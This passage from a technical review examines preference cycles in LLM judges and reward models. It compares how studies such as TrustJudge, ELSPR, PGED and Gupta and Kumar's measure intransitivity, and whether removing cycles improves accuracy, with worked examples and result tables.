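| Llama 3 8B | 10.8% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | 6.0% |

The percentages are shares of "samples", but the appendix that reports them does not define a sample. A sample could be three responses, which would make these per-triple rates, or a prompt with all four responses, which would make them per-set rates. In a set of four that contains a cycle, one or two of its four triples are cyclic, so a per-set rate of 10.8% would mean that 2.7% to 5.4% of triples are cycles.

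The appendix also doesn't report the number of samples. If each percentage came from a separate group of samples, the difference between the two judges' overall rates would reach two standard errors only with about 650 samples per group. The smaller judge's drop from 10.8% to 8.5% would need about 1,300 per group to reach the same threshold. Tripathi and colleagues name a second dataset, HelpSteer2, but give no transitivity results for it.

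It is also unclear whether the judges could declare ties. They could in the paper's main experiments, and a tie between A and C would count as a violation under the definition above. But ties were rare in those experiments, where two other Llama judges declared them in only 2.4% and 3.2% of comparisons between responses that followed their instructions equally well. If ties were also rare on UltraFeedback, most of the violations are cycles.

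Tripathi and colleagues also asked the Llama 3 judges to rank three responses, A, B and C, at once. When the prompt listed C last, replacing it with another response, D, reversed the order of A and B in 10.5% of samples for the 8B model and 7.1% for the 70B model. When C's position was first, the rates rose to 17.0% and 13.5%. A published ranking such as Nectar's would hide both this kind of inconsistency and any cycles.

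### Two ways to combine the same answers

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared several ways of turning a judge's answers into a verdict. Its transitivity test used MT-Bench, which has up to 3,200 triples of answers. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B judged each pair in both orders and had to name one response as better.

One procedure takes the judge's most likely answer in each order. If the answer is the same response in both orders, that response wins; otherwise the pair is a tie. The other procedure averages the judge's probabilities over the two orders, and the response with more than half the probability wins.

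The next table shows the results of applying both to the position-bias model from the AlpacaEval section. The model scores A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, and gives the first response a log-odds bonus of 1.5.

| Pair | Probability of choosing the better response when it comes first | When it comes second | Result from most likely answers | Result from average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.92 | 0.38 | tie | A wins (0.65) |
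| B and C | 0.92 | 0.38 | tie | B wins (0.65) |
| A and C | 0.97 | 0.62 | A wins | A wins (0.80) |

With the most likely answers, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C, which violates transitivity. The averages recover the judge's order of A, B, C.

The researchers classed a triple as intransitive unless its results fit a ranking that allows ties. This definition covers the same 14 patterns that Xu and colleagues counted, only two of which are cycles.

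| Judge | Most likely answers | Average probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with reasoning | 23.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, verdict only | 21.8% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 2.2% | 0.3% |

Even a judge that guessed independently in each order would have a lower violation rate under the second procedure. The first procedure would produce ties on half of the pairs, and the formula from the AlpacaEval section gives a violation rate of 59%. Averaging the probabilities would leave almost no ties and lower the rate to 25%. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell by a larger factor, which suggests that averaging also recovered preferences that position bias had hidden. With reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities for the same pair differed by an average of 0.31 between the two orders, compared with 0.11 for GPT-4o.

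Averaging also brought the verdicts closer to human ones. On MT-Bench pairs where all the human voters agreed, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with reasoning rose from 76.2% to 80.0%. A tie earned half a point, so the increase means the averages broke ties correctly more often than not.

But the most transitive setting was not the most accurate. With average probabilities, reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 76.5% to 80.0% but also raised its violations from 2.3% to 4.0%. Reasoning also raised GPT-4-Turbo's violations on AlpacaEval. The likely cause in both cases is that reasoning makes the judge's probabilities more extreme.

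The researchers also had GPT-4o relabel 1,000 Nectar prompts by comparing the responses in pairs on a five-point scale, without reasoning. They averaged its probabilities over both orders of each pair. The violation rate was 2.0%, or about 700 violations in total, since each prompt's seven responses make 35 triples. If all of these are cycles, they could fall in as few as 5% of the prompts, because up to 14 of a prompt's 35 triples can be cyclic, or in as many as 70%, with one cycle per prompt.

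The Nectar rate is more than six times GPT-4o's 0.3% rate on MT-Bench without reasoning. But the rating scale, prompts and responses all differ, so this does not show that GPT-4o's preferences are less transitive on Nectar.

### Scoring one response at a time

A judge can also score each response separately, on a scale of 1 to 9 in this study. Comparing responses by their average or most likely score cannot produce cycles, because numbers have an order.

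Cycles can return if the researcher compares the full distributions of scores. One method in the study asks which response would get the higher score more often if the judge scored both many times. Suppose that a judge gives these scores with equal probability:

- A gets 2, 4 or 9;
- B gets 1, 6 or 8;
- C gets 3, 5 or 7.

A outscores B, B outscores C, and C outscores A, each in five of the nine combinations. All three responses have an average score of 5, so comparing averages would give a three-way tie. The nontransitive dice behind Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries work the same way.

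Such cycles can occur only when scores are widely spread, but the judges' scores were much more concentrated. This method produced violations in at most 0.6% of triples for GPT-4o and 0.1% for Llama-3.1-8B.

These low rates are weak evidence about whether the judges' preferences are transitive, because the procedure rules out nearly all cycles in advance. Separate scoring can also be less accurate. GPT-4o's average scores agreed with the unanimous human votes on at most 83.6% of pairs, while its direct comparisons agreed on 87.3%. For Llama-3.1-8B, separate scoring was slightly more accurate, at 81.5% against 80.0%.

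### Ties in the TrustJudge results

Wang and colleagues measured transitivity in sets of four and five responses to prompts from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. A set is inconsistent if any three of its responses show one of two patterns:

- A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C;
- A ties with B and B ties with C, but A does not tie with C.

Both patterns include ties, and together they cover the same 14 violations as before. The results are per-set rates.

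The baseline procedure shows the judge each pair in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts differ. TrustJudge, the proposed replacement, adds up the judge's probability of each outcome (win, loss or tie) over both orders and chooses the outcome with the highest total.

| Judge | Sets of four, baseline | Sets of four, TrustJudge | Sets of five, baseline | Sets of five, TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
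| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4% | 8.1% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 3.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% | 1.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 2.8% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

TrustJudge also has a probabilistic scoring method, which averages over the numerical scores a judge might give a single response. The drop in the table comes from combining the pairwise probabilities, not from this method.

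Wang and colleagues found that most of the baseline violations came from ties. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites work attributing 85% to 90% of transitivity violations to ties, and argues that judges are inconsistent mainly on close pairs.

Another TrustJudge experiment supports this explanation. When the two orders gave different verdicts, a second method kept the verdict from the order that made the text more predictable to the judge model. This method ignores how strongly the judge preferred either response, yet it reduced the rate for sets of four from 20.3% to 6.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 11.7% to 4.5% for GPT-4o. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from not recording disagreements as ties.

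TrustJudge's verdicts also matched the reference labels more often, with Llama-3.1-8B's exact matches rising from 75.7% to 81.7%. However, this measure counts a tie as an error when the reference label is a win for one response, so it favors methods that produce fewer ties.

The baseline rates transfer poorly between studies. Llama-3.1-8B was inconsistent on 20.3% of sets of four. An inconsistent set has between one and four violations among its four triples, so this corresponds to a per-triple rate between 5% and 20%. On MT-Bench alone, the same model's rate was higher, at 22% to 23%, even though both studies recorded disagreements between the two orders as ties. GPT-4o's rate was lower on MT-Bench, at 2% to 3% compared with 3% to 12% here. The studies differed in their prompts, their responses and the option to declare a tie.

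A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a baseline intransitivity rate of 44.6% for sets of four, more than twice that of the ordinary version. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge. TrustJudge's averaging reduced the rate to 11.4%, so more extreme probabilities after reasoning could also contribute, as in the other two studies.

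### Cycles built from different criteria

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* creates cycles in its artificial test sets by comparing UltraFeedback scores on different criteria from one comparison to the next. Its example uses honesty for two of the three comparisons and helpfulness for the third. Suppose the scores are as follows.

| Response | Honesty | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 5 |
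| C | 5 | 4 |

Response A beats response B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. But the ranking is C > A > B on honesty alone, B > C > A on helpfulness alone, and C > B > A on the average of the two. The cycle exists only because the dataset's builder compared B and C on a different criterion. This method can produce a cycle whenever two criteria disagree about the top and bottom responses of a triple.

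These sets were meant to test a general preference model, which replaces the reward model and can represent cycles. In its simplest form, the model places each response on a circle, and a response beats any other less than half a turn ahead of it. Three responses spaced a third of a turn apart form a cycle.

This model reached 100% accuracy on all four test sets, while a Bradley–Terry reward model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* compares the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing, but a single score per response can match at most two of the three comparisons in any cycle, so the highest possible accuracy is 66.7% if the test covers every comparison. Three of the four results are close to that limit.

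Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that the simplest general preference model, which places responses on a circle, cannot represent a cycle together with a response that beats all its members. Three responses that form a cycle are spread around the whole circle, so no fourth response can have all of them within half a turn ahead of it, which it would need in order to beat them all. Using more than one circle can solve this in some cases but not all.

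Their own model adds an ordinary score to the circular part, similar to Singh and Davidov's split. To test it, they built a second kind of dataset from UltraFeedback, in which a fourth response outscores the three members of a cycle on every chosen criterion. During training, accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75%, as the models learned that the fourth response wins, and then to 100% as they learned the cycle. A model that predicts the fourth response's three wins correctly and guesses on the other three pairs would score 75% on average.

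Results on ordinary preference data show little sign of cycles. Huang and colleagues trained several reward models on real preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model must usually pick the best of four responses. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, Bradley–Terry averaged 70.10%, the better of two general preference models averaged 70.08%, and the better of two combined models averaged 70.95%.

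Even the combined model's small gain may not come from cycles at all. If the circular part represented only cycles, it would average to zero across responses, but in one of the trained models it did not. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may also have learned some of the ordinary ranking.

### Do annotators switch criteria?

Huang and colleagues write that human preferences are often cyclic, citing Tversky's 1969 experiments among other work. The constructed datasets would be realistic if annotators, like the datasets' builders, judged one pair by honesty and the next by helpfulness. No study appears to have shown that annotators of language-model responses do this, although there are reasons to expect it.

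Judging instructions often list many criteria with no rule for weighing them. The MT-Bench and Nectar judges, for example, had to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail and ethicality. A judge comparing two responses directly may also focus on whatever differs most between them. If both are equally accurate, the judge may choose by tone or length, even if it chooses by accuracy in the next comparison.

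There is some evidence of this in LLM judges. Tripathi and colleagues told judges to consider only whether a response followed three formatting instructions, then paired a response that followed all three with a more assertive one that broke one or more. In direct comparisons, the assertive tone made the judges much less accurate when the response broke one or two instructions, but had less effect when it broke all three. The tone barely affected the scores judges gave each response separately.

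This resembles Tversky's rule, in which a person ignores a small difference on one attribute and decides by another. But a judge with fixed weights could behave the same way. Suppose each broken instruction lowers a response's score by 1 point and an assertive tone raises it by 2.5. The assertive response then wins if it breaks one or two instructions and loses if it breaks three. No cycle is possible, though, because every response has a single score. Tripathi and colleagues did not test these responses for cycles, so their results fit both explanations.

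On UltraFeedback, the Llama 3 judges had lower violation rates when they considered only instruction following. This is also consistent with criterion switching, since judges have less opportunity to switch when they use a single criterion. However, most of the violations remained, and the drop could be due to chance if the sample was small.

As a direct test, annotators could compare all three pairs from each constructed cycle in both orders and on several occasions, without seeing the scores. If they weighed the criteria in a fixed way and made random errors that followed the Bradley–Terry model, they would produce cycles in the predicted direction no more often than in the opposite direction.

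An excess in the predicted direction would still not be enough, because a mixture of orderings could cause it. Someone who judged the example above by either honesty or helpfulness, picked at random with equal probability for each comparison, would choose A over B half the time, B over C half the time, and C over A every time. With one vote per pair, their choices would form the predicted cycle 25% of the time and never the opposite cycle.

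The triangle inequality from the gamble experiments can distinguish this person from someone whose criterion depends on the pair. For any mixture of orderings, the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A add up to at most 2, and for this person the sum is exactly 2. For an annotator who always uses honesty to compare A and B, helpfulness for B and C, and honesty for C and A, the sum would be nearly 3. If the same annotator then judged all three pairs on honesty alone, their choices should follow the order C, A, B instead of forming a cycle.

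## Cycles in whole sets of responses, and what happens when they are removed

Published rates of intransitivity for LLM judges range from under 5% to over 60%, sometimes on the same benchmark. Much of the gap arises because some rates are the percentage of triples that are intransitive, others the percentage of whole sets that contain a cycle, and others the percentage of individual responses that are in a cycle.

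A tournament graph has one point for each response and one arrow for each pair, running from the winner to the loser. A strongly connected component is a group of responses, as large as possible, in which a path of arrows leads from any member to any other. A response that belongs to no cycle is a component on its own.

Suppose a judge compares five responses. A beats all the others, E loses to all the others, and B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. The graph has three components: A alone, the group B, C and D, and E alone. One of the ten triples is a cycle, so the per-triple rate is 10%. Three of the five responses, or 60%, are in a cycle. The whole set counts toward the per-set rate because it contains a cycle.

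Reversing the vote between A and E joins all five responses into one component, because following the arrows can then lead from any response to any other. The share of responses in a cycle rises to 100%, while the per-triple rate is only 40%.

### How the per-set rate grows

For n responses there are n! possible rankings but 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible patterns of votes. If a judge flips a coin for each pair, then

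P(at least one cycle) = 1 − n! / 2^(n(n−1)/2)

The table also shows two judges with a fixed ranking who contradict it at random, in 10% of votes for one judge and 2% for the other.

| Responses in the set | Coin flips | 10% of votes wrong | 2% of votes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 9% | 2% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 25% | 6% |
| 5 | 88% | 45% | 11% |
| 7 | 99.8% | 78% | 26% |
| 8 | 99.98% | 88% | 34% |
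| 10 | over 99.99% | 98% | 52% |

The per-triple rates stay at 25%, 9% and 2% however large the set is, but larger sets contain more triples. A judge who is wrong on one vote in fifty therefore produces at least one cycle in half of all sets of ten responses.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used sets of that size in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*. They had Llama 3 70B write ten answers to each problem and asked other models to compare every pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, 64% of the sets contained a cycle on HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems, and 38% did on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The table shows that a few wrong votes per set could produce rates this high. One model's ten answers to the same problem probably also include several that are equally good, and there is no correct order for a judge to follow when it has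 to choose between them.

### What the 68% in ELSPR counts

*ELSPR* reports the highest rates, and it uses the same AlpacaEval instructions on which GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity in under 10% of triples. Its main judge was Alibaba's large model Qwen2.5-Max, which explained its reasoning before each verdict. The judge compared seven models' responses to each instruction in pairs, saw each pair in both orders, and had to choose a winner each time. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie, drawn as an arrow in both directions.

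The study then looked for strongly connected components of three or more responses, excluding components in which every pair was tied. The reported rate is the share of responses in such components, not of triples or sets of responses. For Qwen2.5-Max, it ranged from 63.68% to 75.36% across AlpacaEval's five subsets, and the headline figure of 67.96% is the unweighted average of the five. The percentages imply that 3,770 of 5,635 responses, or 66.9%, were in these components.

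Two-way arrows make the measure very sensitive to ties. The position-biased judge from the MT-Bench example scores responses one point apart and gives a bonus of 1.5 to whichever response comes first. With seven responses, it would tie on each neighbouring pair and judge every other pair correctly. The ties would link the whole set into one component, making the rate 100%, even though no response beats one that the judge scores higher, so the wins alone contain no cycle.

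Other judges had similar rates: 81.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, 70.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 56.6% for Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. A judge that guessed independently in each order would have a rate above 99%. When the prompt allowed ties, the average for Qwen2.5-Max rose to 76.6%.

*ELSPR* also uses a second measure, structural entropy, to describe how clear the overall ranking is. Let w_i be the number of wins for response i, with a tie counting as a win for both sides. Let V_j be the total wins of component j, and V the total for the whole graph. Let g_j be the number of wins by members of component j over responses outside it, ignoring wins between two single-response components. Then

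H = −Σ_j (g_j/V) log₂(V_j/V) − Σ_j (V_j/V) Σ_i (w_i/V_j) log₂(w_i/V_j)

where the inner sum covers the responses in component j. Dividing H by log₂ n puts it on a common scale for sets of different sizes.

A strict ranking has an entropy of 0, because every component is a single response. The five-response example, with its one cycle, has an entropy of 0.68. If all the responses are in one component and have equal wins, the entropy is 1. Qwen2.5-Max averaged 0.81. A set in which every pair ties also has an entropy of 1, even though complete indifference is transitive. Entropy therefore measures how decisively a judge ranks the responses, not cycles in particular.

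### Filtering the training data

Developers often train small judges on the verdicts of large ones. The researchers suspected that small judges learn intransitive preferences this way, so they used Qwen2.5-Max to compare responses from 14 further models and filtered the results. Within each component, the filter orders the responses by number of wins and treats those with equal wins as tied. It then keeps only the verdicts that match this order, about 80% of the total.

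For each AlpacaEval subset, they trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on the full data and on the filtered data, then tested every resulting judge on all five subsets.

| Average result | Full data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in intransitive components | 64.28% | 50.50% |
| Structural entropy | 0.811 | 0.723 |
| Agreement with human majority | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| Correlation with human ranking of models | 0.96 | 0.97 |

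Training on less data does not by itself explain the drop in intransitivity. Judges trained with a random 20% of the verdicts removed averaged 60.1% when tested on the subset they had trained on, compared with 59.9% for the full data and 46.7% for the filtered data. Filtering also lowered the average for Llama 3.1 8B, from 60.6% to 48.1%.

The gain in agreement with people is much smaller, at 0.6 percentage points, or roughly four of the human test's approximately 650 questions. A single agreement rate near 67% has a standard error of 1.8 points. Filtering did not worsen the result for any of the five training subsets, but all five used the same test questions. Qwen2.5-Max itself agreed with people 68.9% of the time, more than the filtered judges did, although its judgments placed far more responses in intransitive components.

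Besides cycles, the filter removes some verdicts that depend on which response is shown first. When swapping two responses changes the verdict, arrows run both ways between them, which puts both in the same component. Because the prompt allowed no ties, at most one of the two conflicting verdicts can match the rebuilt order, so the filter discards at least one. The trained judges may therefore have become more transitive because they learned less position bias. A control that removed only these position-dependent verdicts would test this, but the random control does not.

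The published version of *ELSPR* adds a check by human annotators. Annotators agreed with one another 34.4% of the time on the discarded data and 52.6% on the data the filter kept. The model's verdicts matched the human ones 51.2% of the time on the discarded data and 80.6% on the rest. This is good evidence that the discarded pairs were hard to judge. The results fit both random error and position bias, since a judge that always picks the first response will match a human choice about half the time.

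*ELSPR* itself describes a cycle that is neither. Suppose a judge prefers whichever response is better on at least two of three criteria.

| Response | Rigour | Vividness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

Response A beats B on rigour and vividness, B beats C on rigour and richness, and C beats A on vividness and richness. A judge who prefers whichever response wins on two of the three criteria will give the same three answers every time, so the cycle is a real preference. If the three responses do equally well against the rest of the set, the filter will mark all three pairs as ties and discard the judge's verdicts.

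### Sets of five, with and without a correct order

An earlier study avoided the problem of comparing sets of different sizes. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, drew up to 1,000 random subsets of K items from each larger set and counted the share without a cycle. They mainly used K = 5 and tested ten models on three tasks:

- choosing the more coherent of two summaries;
- choosing the document more relevant to a search query;
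- deciding which of two events in a short story happened later.

The table shows their results converted to the share of five-item subsets that contain a cycle. In each cell, the first figure is for direct verdicts and the second is for verdicts given after written reasoning.

| Judge | Summaries | Documents | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11.7% / 57.4% | 31.9% / 49.2% | 11.6% / 59.5% |
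| Llama 3 8B | 9.0% / 35.0% | 27.0% / 30.7% | 11.8% / 37.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.9% / 35.3% | 9.5% / 35.1% | 4.1% / 33.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.2% / 26.0% | 10.1% / 10.1% | 4.0% / 16.2% |
| Phi-3-medium | 3.8% / 17.7% | 6.3% / 11.0% | 6.6% / 18.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.5% / 36.7% | 10.2% / 20.7% | 13.8% / 31.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 6.9% / 20.6% | 4.9% / 5.8% | 6.2% / 18.4% |
| Average of all ten models | 9.2% / 35.9% | 12.8% / 27.6% | 7.2% / 30.4% |

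The event task is the most informative because events have an order in time, so any cycle must be a mistake or a product of the procedure. Yet the judges produced cycles among events almost as often as among summaries, where tastes can differ. Cycle rates of this size can therefore arise without cyclic preferences.

The direct verdicts probably make the judges look more consistent than they are. As written, the study's algorithm builds each graph from one presentation order, with the lower-numbered item always first. A judge that always picked the first item would prefer item 1 to items 2 and 3, and item 2 to item 3, so it would score as perfectly transitive. On AlpacaEval, where Xu and colleagues showed pairs in random order, the same bias created cycles.

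The results for summaries suggest that this happened. Llama 2 7B agreed with human annotators on only 57.5% of pairs and gave the same verdict in both orders on 57.5%, not far from guessing. Yet 11.7% of its five-item subsets contained a cycle, compared with 88% for a judge that chooses at random. Mistral 7B had one of the lowest cycle rates but gave the same verdict in both orders on only 59.9% of pairs.

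Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest that written reasoning increases cycles because the judge applies a different standard from one comparison to the next. That would be a mixture of orderings, or a preference that depends on the pair. Randomness is also a likely cause, because the judge's reasoning can differ each time it is asked. The researchers asked each question ten times with reasoning, at a setting that allows random variation, and measured how often a judge's answers matched its majority answer. Judges with more consistent answers also had fewer cycles. This correlation was strong on all three tasks, as it should be if noise causes most cycles.

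### Rates per triple and per document

In their 2026 study of text summaries, Gupta and Kumar reported cycle rates per triple and per article for the same judgements. They took 30 news articles with eight summaries each, which gives 28 pairs and 56 triples per article. Four judges each compared every pair three times on each of four criteria, and could not declare a tie. Each cell gives the per-triple rate, then the share of articles with at least one cycle.

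| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% / 33% | 1.2% / 37% | 3.3% / 67% | 1.1% / 37% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.2% / 50% | 2.5% / 57% | 2.4% / 60% | 2.3% / 50% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% / 50% | 3.6% / 63% | 3.4% / 53% | 2.9% / 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% / 47% | 1.3% / 43% | 2.6% / 53% | 2.0% / 53% |

Gupta and Kumar argue that particular articles have serious inconsistency despite the low per-triple rates, and that this pattern "is not random noise". But a noisy judge would also produce low rates per triple and high rates per article. With eight responses, a judge who gets 2% of votes wrong has cycles in 2% of triples and 34% of sets. Real errors occur mostly on close pairs, where each error creates fewer cyclic triples, so even more articles can have cycles at the same per-triple rate.

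Noise also makes cycles bunch together within articles. If a judge wrongly prefers the worst of eight summaries to the best, that one vote creates six cyclic triples. In the study's most extreme case, Mistral Small's coherence judgments on one article had cycles in 17 of 56 triples (30.4%). Coin flips would produce 14 on average, and the maximum is 20, so the judge was no more consistent on that article than random guessing.

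Llama 3.1 70B's judgments contained a cycle for twice as many articles on fluency as on coherence. Gupta and Kumar note that the summaries are uniformly fluent, which leaves a judge little to distinguish, so this difference would also be expected from noise. Most of the other differences between criteria are too small to interpret with only 30 articles.

These judges date from 2024 and early 2025. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured newer ones, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Its "Cycle Incidence Rate" is the per-set rate for sets of four responses. Ties produce no arrow, so a cycle must consist entirely of wins. The rates ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

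The responses came from RewardBench 2, where each set has one good response and three worse ones. If a judge always recognises the good response, only the three worse responses can form a cycle. A judge that did this but guessed among the other three would have a cycle in 25% of sets, compared with the 62.5% expected for four equal responses. GPT-5.2's rate of 5.0% is therefore better than guessing, but by a smaller margin than a comparison with 62.5% would imply.

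The prompt affects the cycle rate as much as the model does. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the rate was 6.7% for a prompt with detailed criteria that asked for clear winners, and 2.3% for one that told the judge to declare a tie whenever in doubt. Accuracy also fell, from 85.7% to 76.8%, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and stability can conflict. According to the caption of their prompt comparison, accuracy excludes ties, but the algorithm in their appendix counts a tie as an error. If they used the algorithm as written, the extra ties may account for much of the drop in accuracy. Either way, a developer can lower the cycle rate just by asking the judge for more ties.

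### Methods that remove cycles

Several methods treat cycles as errors to correct before the preferences are used. They remove votes from the tournament graph to eliminate every cycle, usually trying to remove as few as possible. Finding the exact minimum is impractical for large graphs, so most methods use a fast approximation.

PGED, the method in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, adds up several judges' votes in one graph, then removes the cycles. It ranks each response by how many others can be reached from it along the remaining arrows. In the earlier version of the paper, Hu and colleagues tested whether this helps to choose the best of ten answers by Qwen2 72B. The table shows the chosen answers' average score over five benchmarks and their score on HumanEval, which checks answers by running the code.

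| Judge | Average, cycles kept | Average, cycles removed | HumanEval, cycles kept | HumanEval, cycles removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.0 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 64.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.7 | 53.6 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 52.3 | 53.5 | 61.6 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2 72B | 53.1 | 55.0 | 61.0 | 68.9 |
| The three small judges together | 54.9 | 56.1 | 69.3 | 70.7 |

Removing cycles improved the average for every judge. With Qwen2 72B, it gave about 13 more correct answers on HumanEval's 164 problems. These are the most convincing gains from any of the removal methods, because HumanEval's tests do not depend on another judge's opinion.

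Part of the gain may come from the ranking rule. In a graph with cycles, every member of a component has paths to the same responses, so they all get the same rank, and PGED breaks ties by label. If the version that keeps cycles uses the same rule, the choice among members of the top component is arbitrary and doesn't depend on how many comparisons each one won. However, Hu and colleagues also tried picking the response with the most votes from the three small judges, which averaged 53.7, below PGED's 56.1.

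*Voting with the Graph* applies the same idea to training, with a method called Topological Consensus Rewards. For each prompt, the model being trained writes several responses and a judge compares every pair. The method builds an approximate ranking, deletes the votes that contradict it, and rewards each response by its remaining wins minus losses. Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way on 1,000 prompts and measured its performance on Arena-Hard. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs of each method.

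| How the method handles the votes | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Keeps all votes and rewards the win rate | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Deletes a random vote from each cycle | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Reverses a random vote in each cycle | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| Fits one score per response by least squares | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Topological Consensus Rewards | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

The 1.3-point lead over the win rate is about two standard errors. It is also hard to attribute to cycles, because the least-squares method deletes nothing and scores only 0.4 points lower. When the judge has picked a winner for every pair, the least-squares scores are wins minus losses, divided by the number of responses. After the usual rescaling within each group of responses, they give the same reward as the win rate. The 0.9-point difference between least squares and the win rate must therefore come from the handling of ties or from chance.

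Chance alone can produce differences of this size. In a second experiment with apparently the same model, judge and prompt, the win rate scored 50.6 instead of 51.6, and Topological Consensus Rewards scored 51.8 instead of 52.9. The new method still led by about the same margin, and it also led with three other judge prompts and with a smaller model. A small real benefit is therefore plausible, but the method can change rewards only for sets that contain a cycle. With this judge and prompt, 6.7% of the RewardBench 2 sets contained one.

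In Gupta and Kumar's study, removing cycles did not improve agreement with the human ranking overall. They compared each judge's ranking of the eight summarisation systems with a human ranking, before and after removing the smallest set of votes needed to eliminate the cycles, which they computed exactly. Kendall's correlation rose from 0.571 to 0.643 for Llama 3.1, fell from 0.714 to 0.643 for GPT-4o-mini, and stayed the same for the other two judges. With 28 pairs of systems, each change amounts to one pair switching places, which brought Llama 3.1 closer to the human ranking and moved GPT-4o-mini further from it.

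### Whether better accuracy shows that cycles were noise

The theory behind PGED and Topological Consensus Rewards assumes that cycles are noise. Hu and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true order with high probability if every judge's graph is an independent, randomly altered copy of one true graph that has no cycles. Each true preference must also have less than a 50% chance of being reversed. Because the theorem assumes that cycles are random errors, it is not evidence that cycles in real preference data are random errors.

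The same applies to the simulations by Liu, Zhang and colleagues. They started with a true ranking of 8 to 12 responses, reversed 10% to 30% of the votes at random, and ran their method. On average, 85% of the deleted votes were errors, compared with 20% of all votes. But random reversals were the only source of cycles, so there were no genuine cycles for the method to delete by mistake. In the paper's appendix, they list this as a condition of the theory and accept that the method may delete valid preferences where genuine cycles are common.

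Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that reversing votes in a cycle gave a worse training result than deleting them, with scores of 51.0 and 51.6. They take this as a sign that cycles come from random uncertainty and not from firmly held but mistaken preferences. However, the difference is about one standard error. The votes to reverse were also chosen at random, so most reversals would have changed the wrong vote under either explanation.

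Removing cycles can improve accuracy even if the judge repeats them every time. Suppose the correct order of five responses, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D, E. A judge always gets nine of the ten pairs right, but always prefers E to A because E is much longer. This one error creates cycles, and the smallest removal that breaks them all deletes the verdict for E over A. Accuracy rises from 90% for the original verdicts to 100% for those that remain.

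Conversely, removing cycles that really are noise may not improve accuracy. Liu, Guo and colleagues tested this with human comparisons of summaries from OpenAI's dataset. They reversed 10% of the labels at random, then ranked the summaries by their wins and losses and generated new labels from that ranking. Reversing the labels raised the share of five-item subsets with a cycle from 1.6% to 12.4%, and the new labels lowered it to zero.

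| Llama 3 8B trained on | Agreement with people | Five-item subsets with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | 64.3% | 18.9% |
| Labels with 10% reversed | 70.3% | 8.1% |
| Repaired labels | 70.1% | 4.6% |

The trained judge became more transitive but no more accurate, even though the researchers had added the noise themselves. In a separate comparison with equal amounts of data, agreement with people fell from 71.3% to 69.1% after the repair. Ordinary training may already average out random label errors, leaving little for a repair to fix.

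The 1.6% for the original labels is also one of the few measurements of cycles in human votes on responses to the same prompt. It is hard to compare with the rates for LLM judges because people made only about six comparisons per post, so many of the five-summary subsets would have had too few votes to form a cycle.

An increase in accuracy therefore shows that the deleted votes were wrong more often than the ones that remained. It doesn't show why, because random error, position bias and a settled preference for something other than quality would all give the same result.

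A more direct test would be to ask the judge about the deleted pairs again, in both orders, because most random errors should not recur. Gupta and Kumar asked about every pair three times, so their data could provide part of this test, but they do not report how often the votes that formed cycles were unanimous.

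## Repeated questioning of seven open-weight models

Asking a judge the same question many times helps distinguish a settled cycle of preferences from random errors, which average out. Most studies of LLM judges asked about each pair only a few times. Chawla and colleagues questioned seven open-weight models repeatedly and tested whether the resulting choice probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

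Each model compared 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks call for judgement: which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The car task comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. The other two tasks have correct answers: which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. In every task, the models compared all 1,225 pairs under eight conditions, which combined four prompt wordings with both presentation orders. They answered several times in each condition, though the paper does not say how many.

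### How the test works

The test compares the observed shortfall from strong transitivity with the shortfall that chance would produce.

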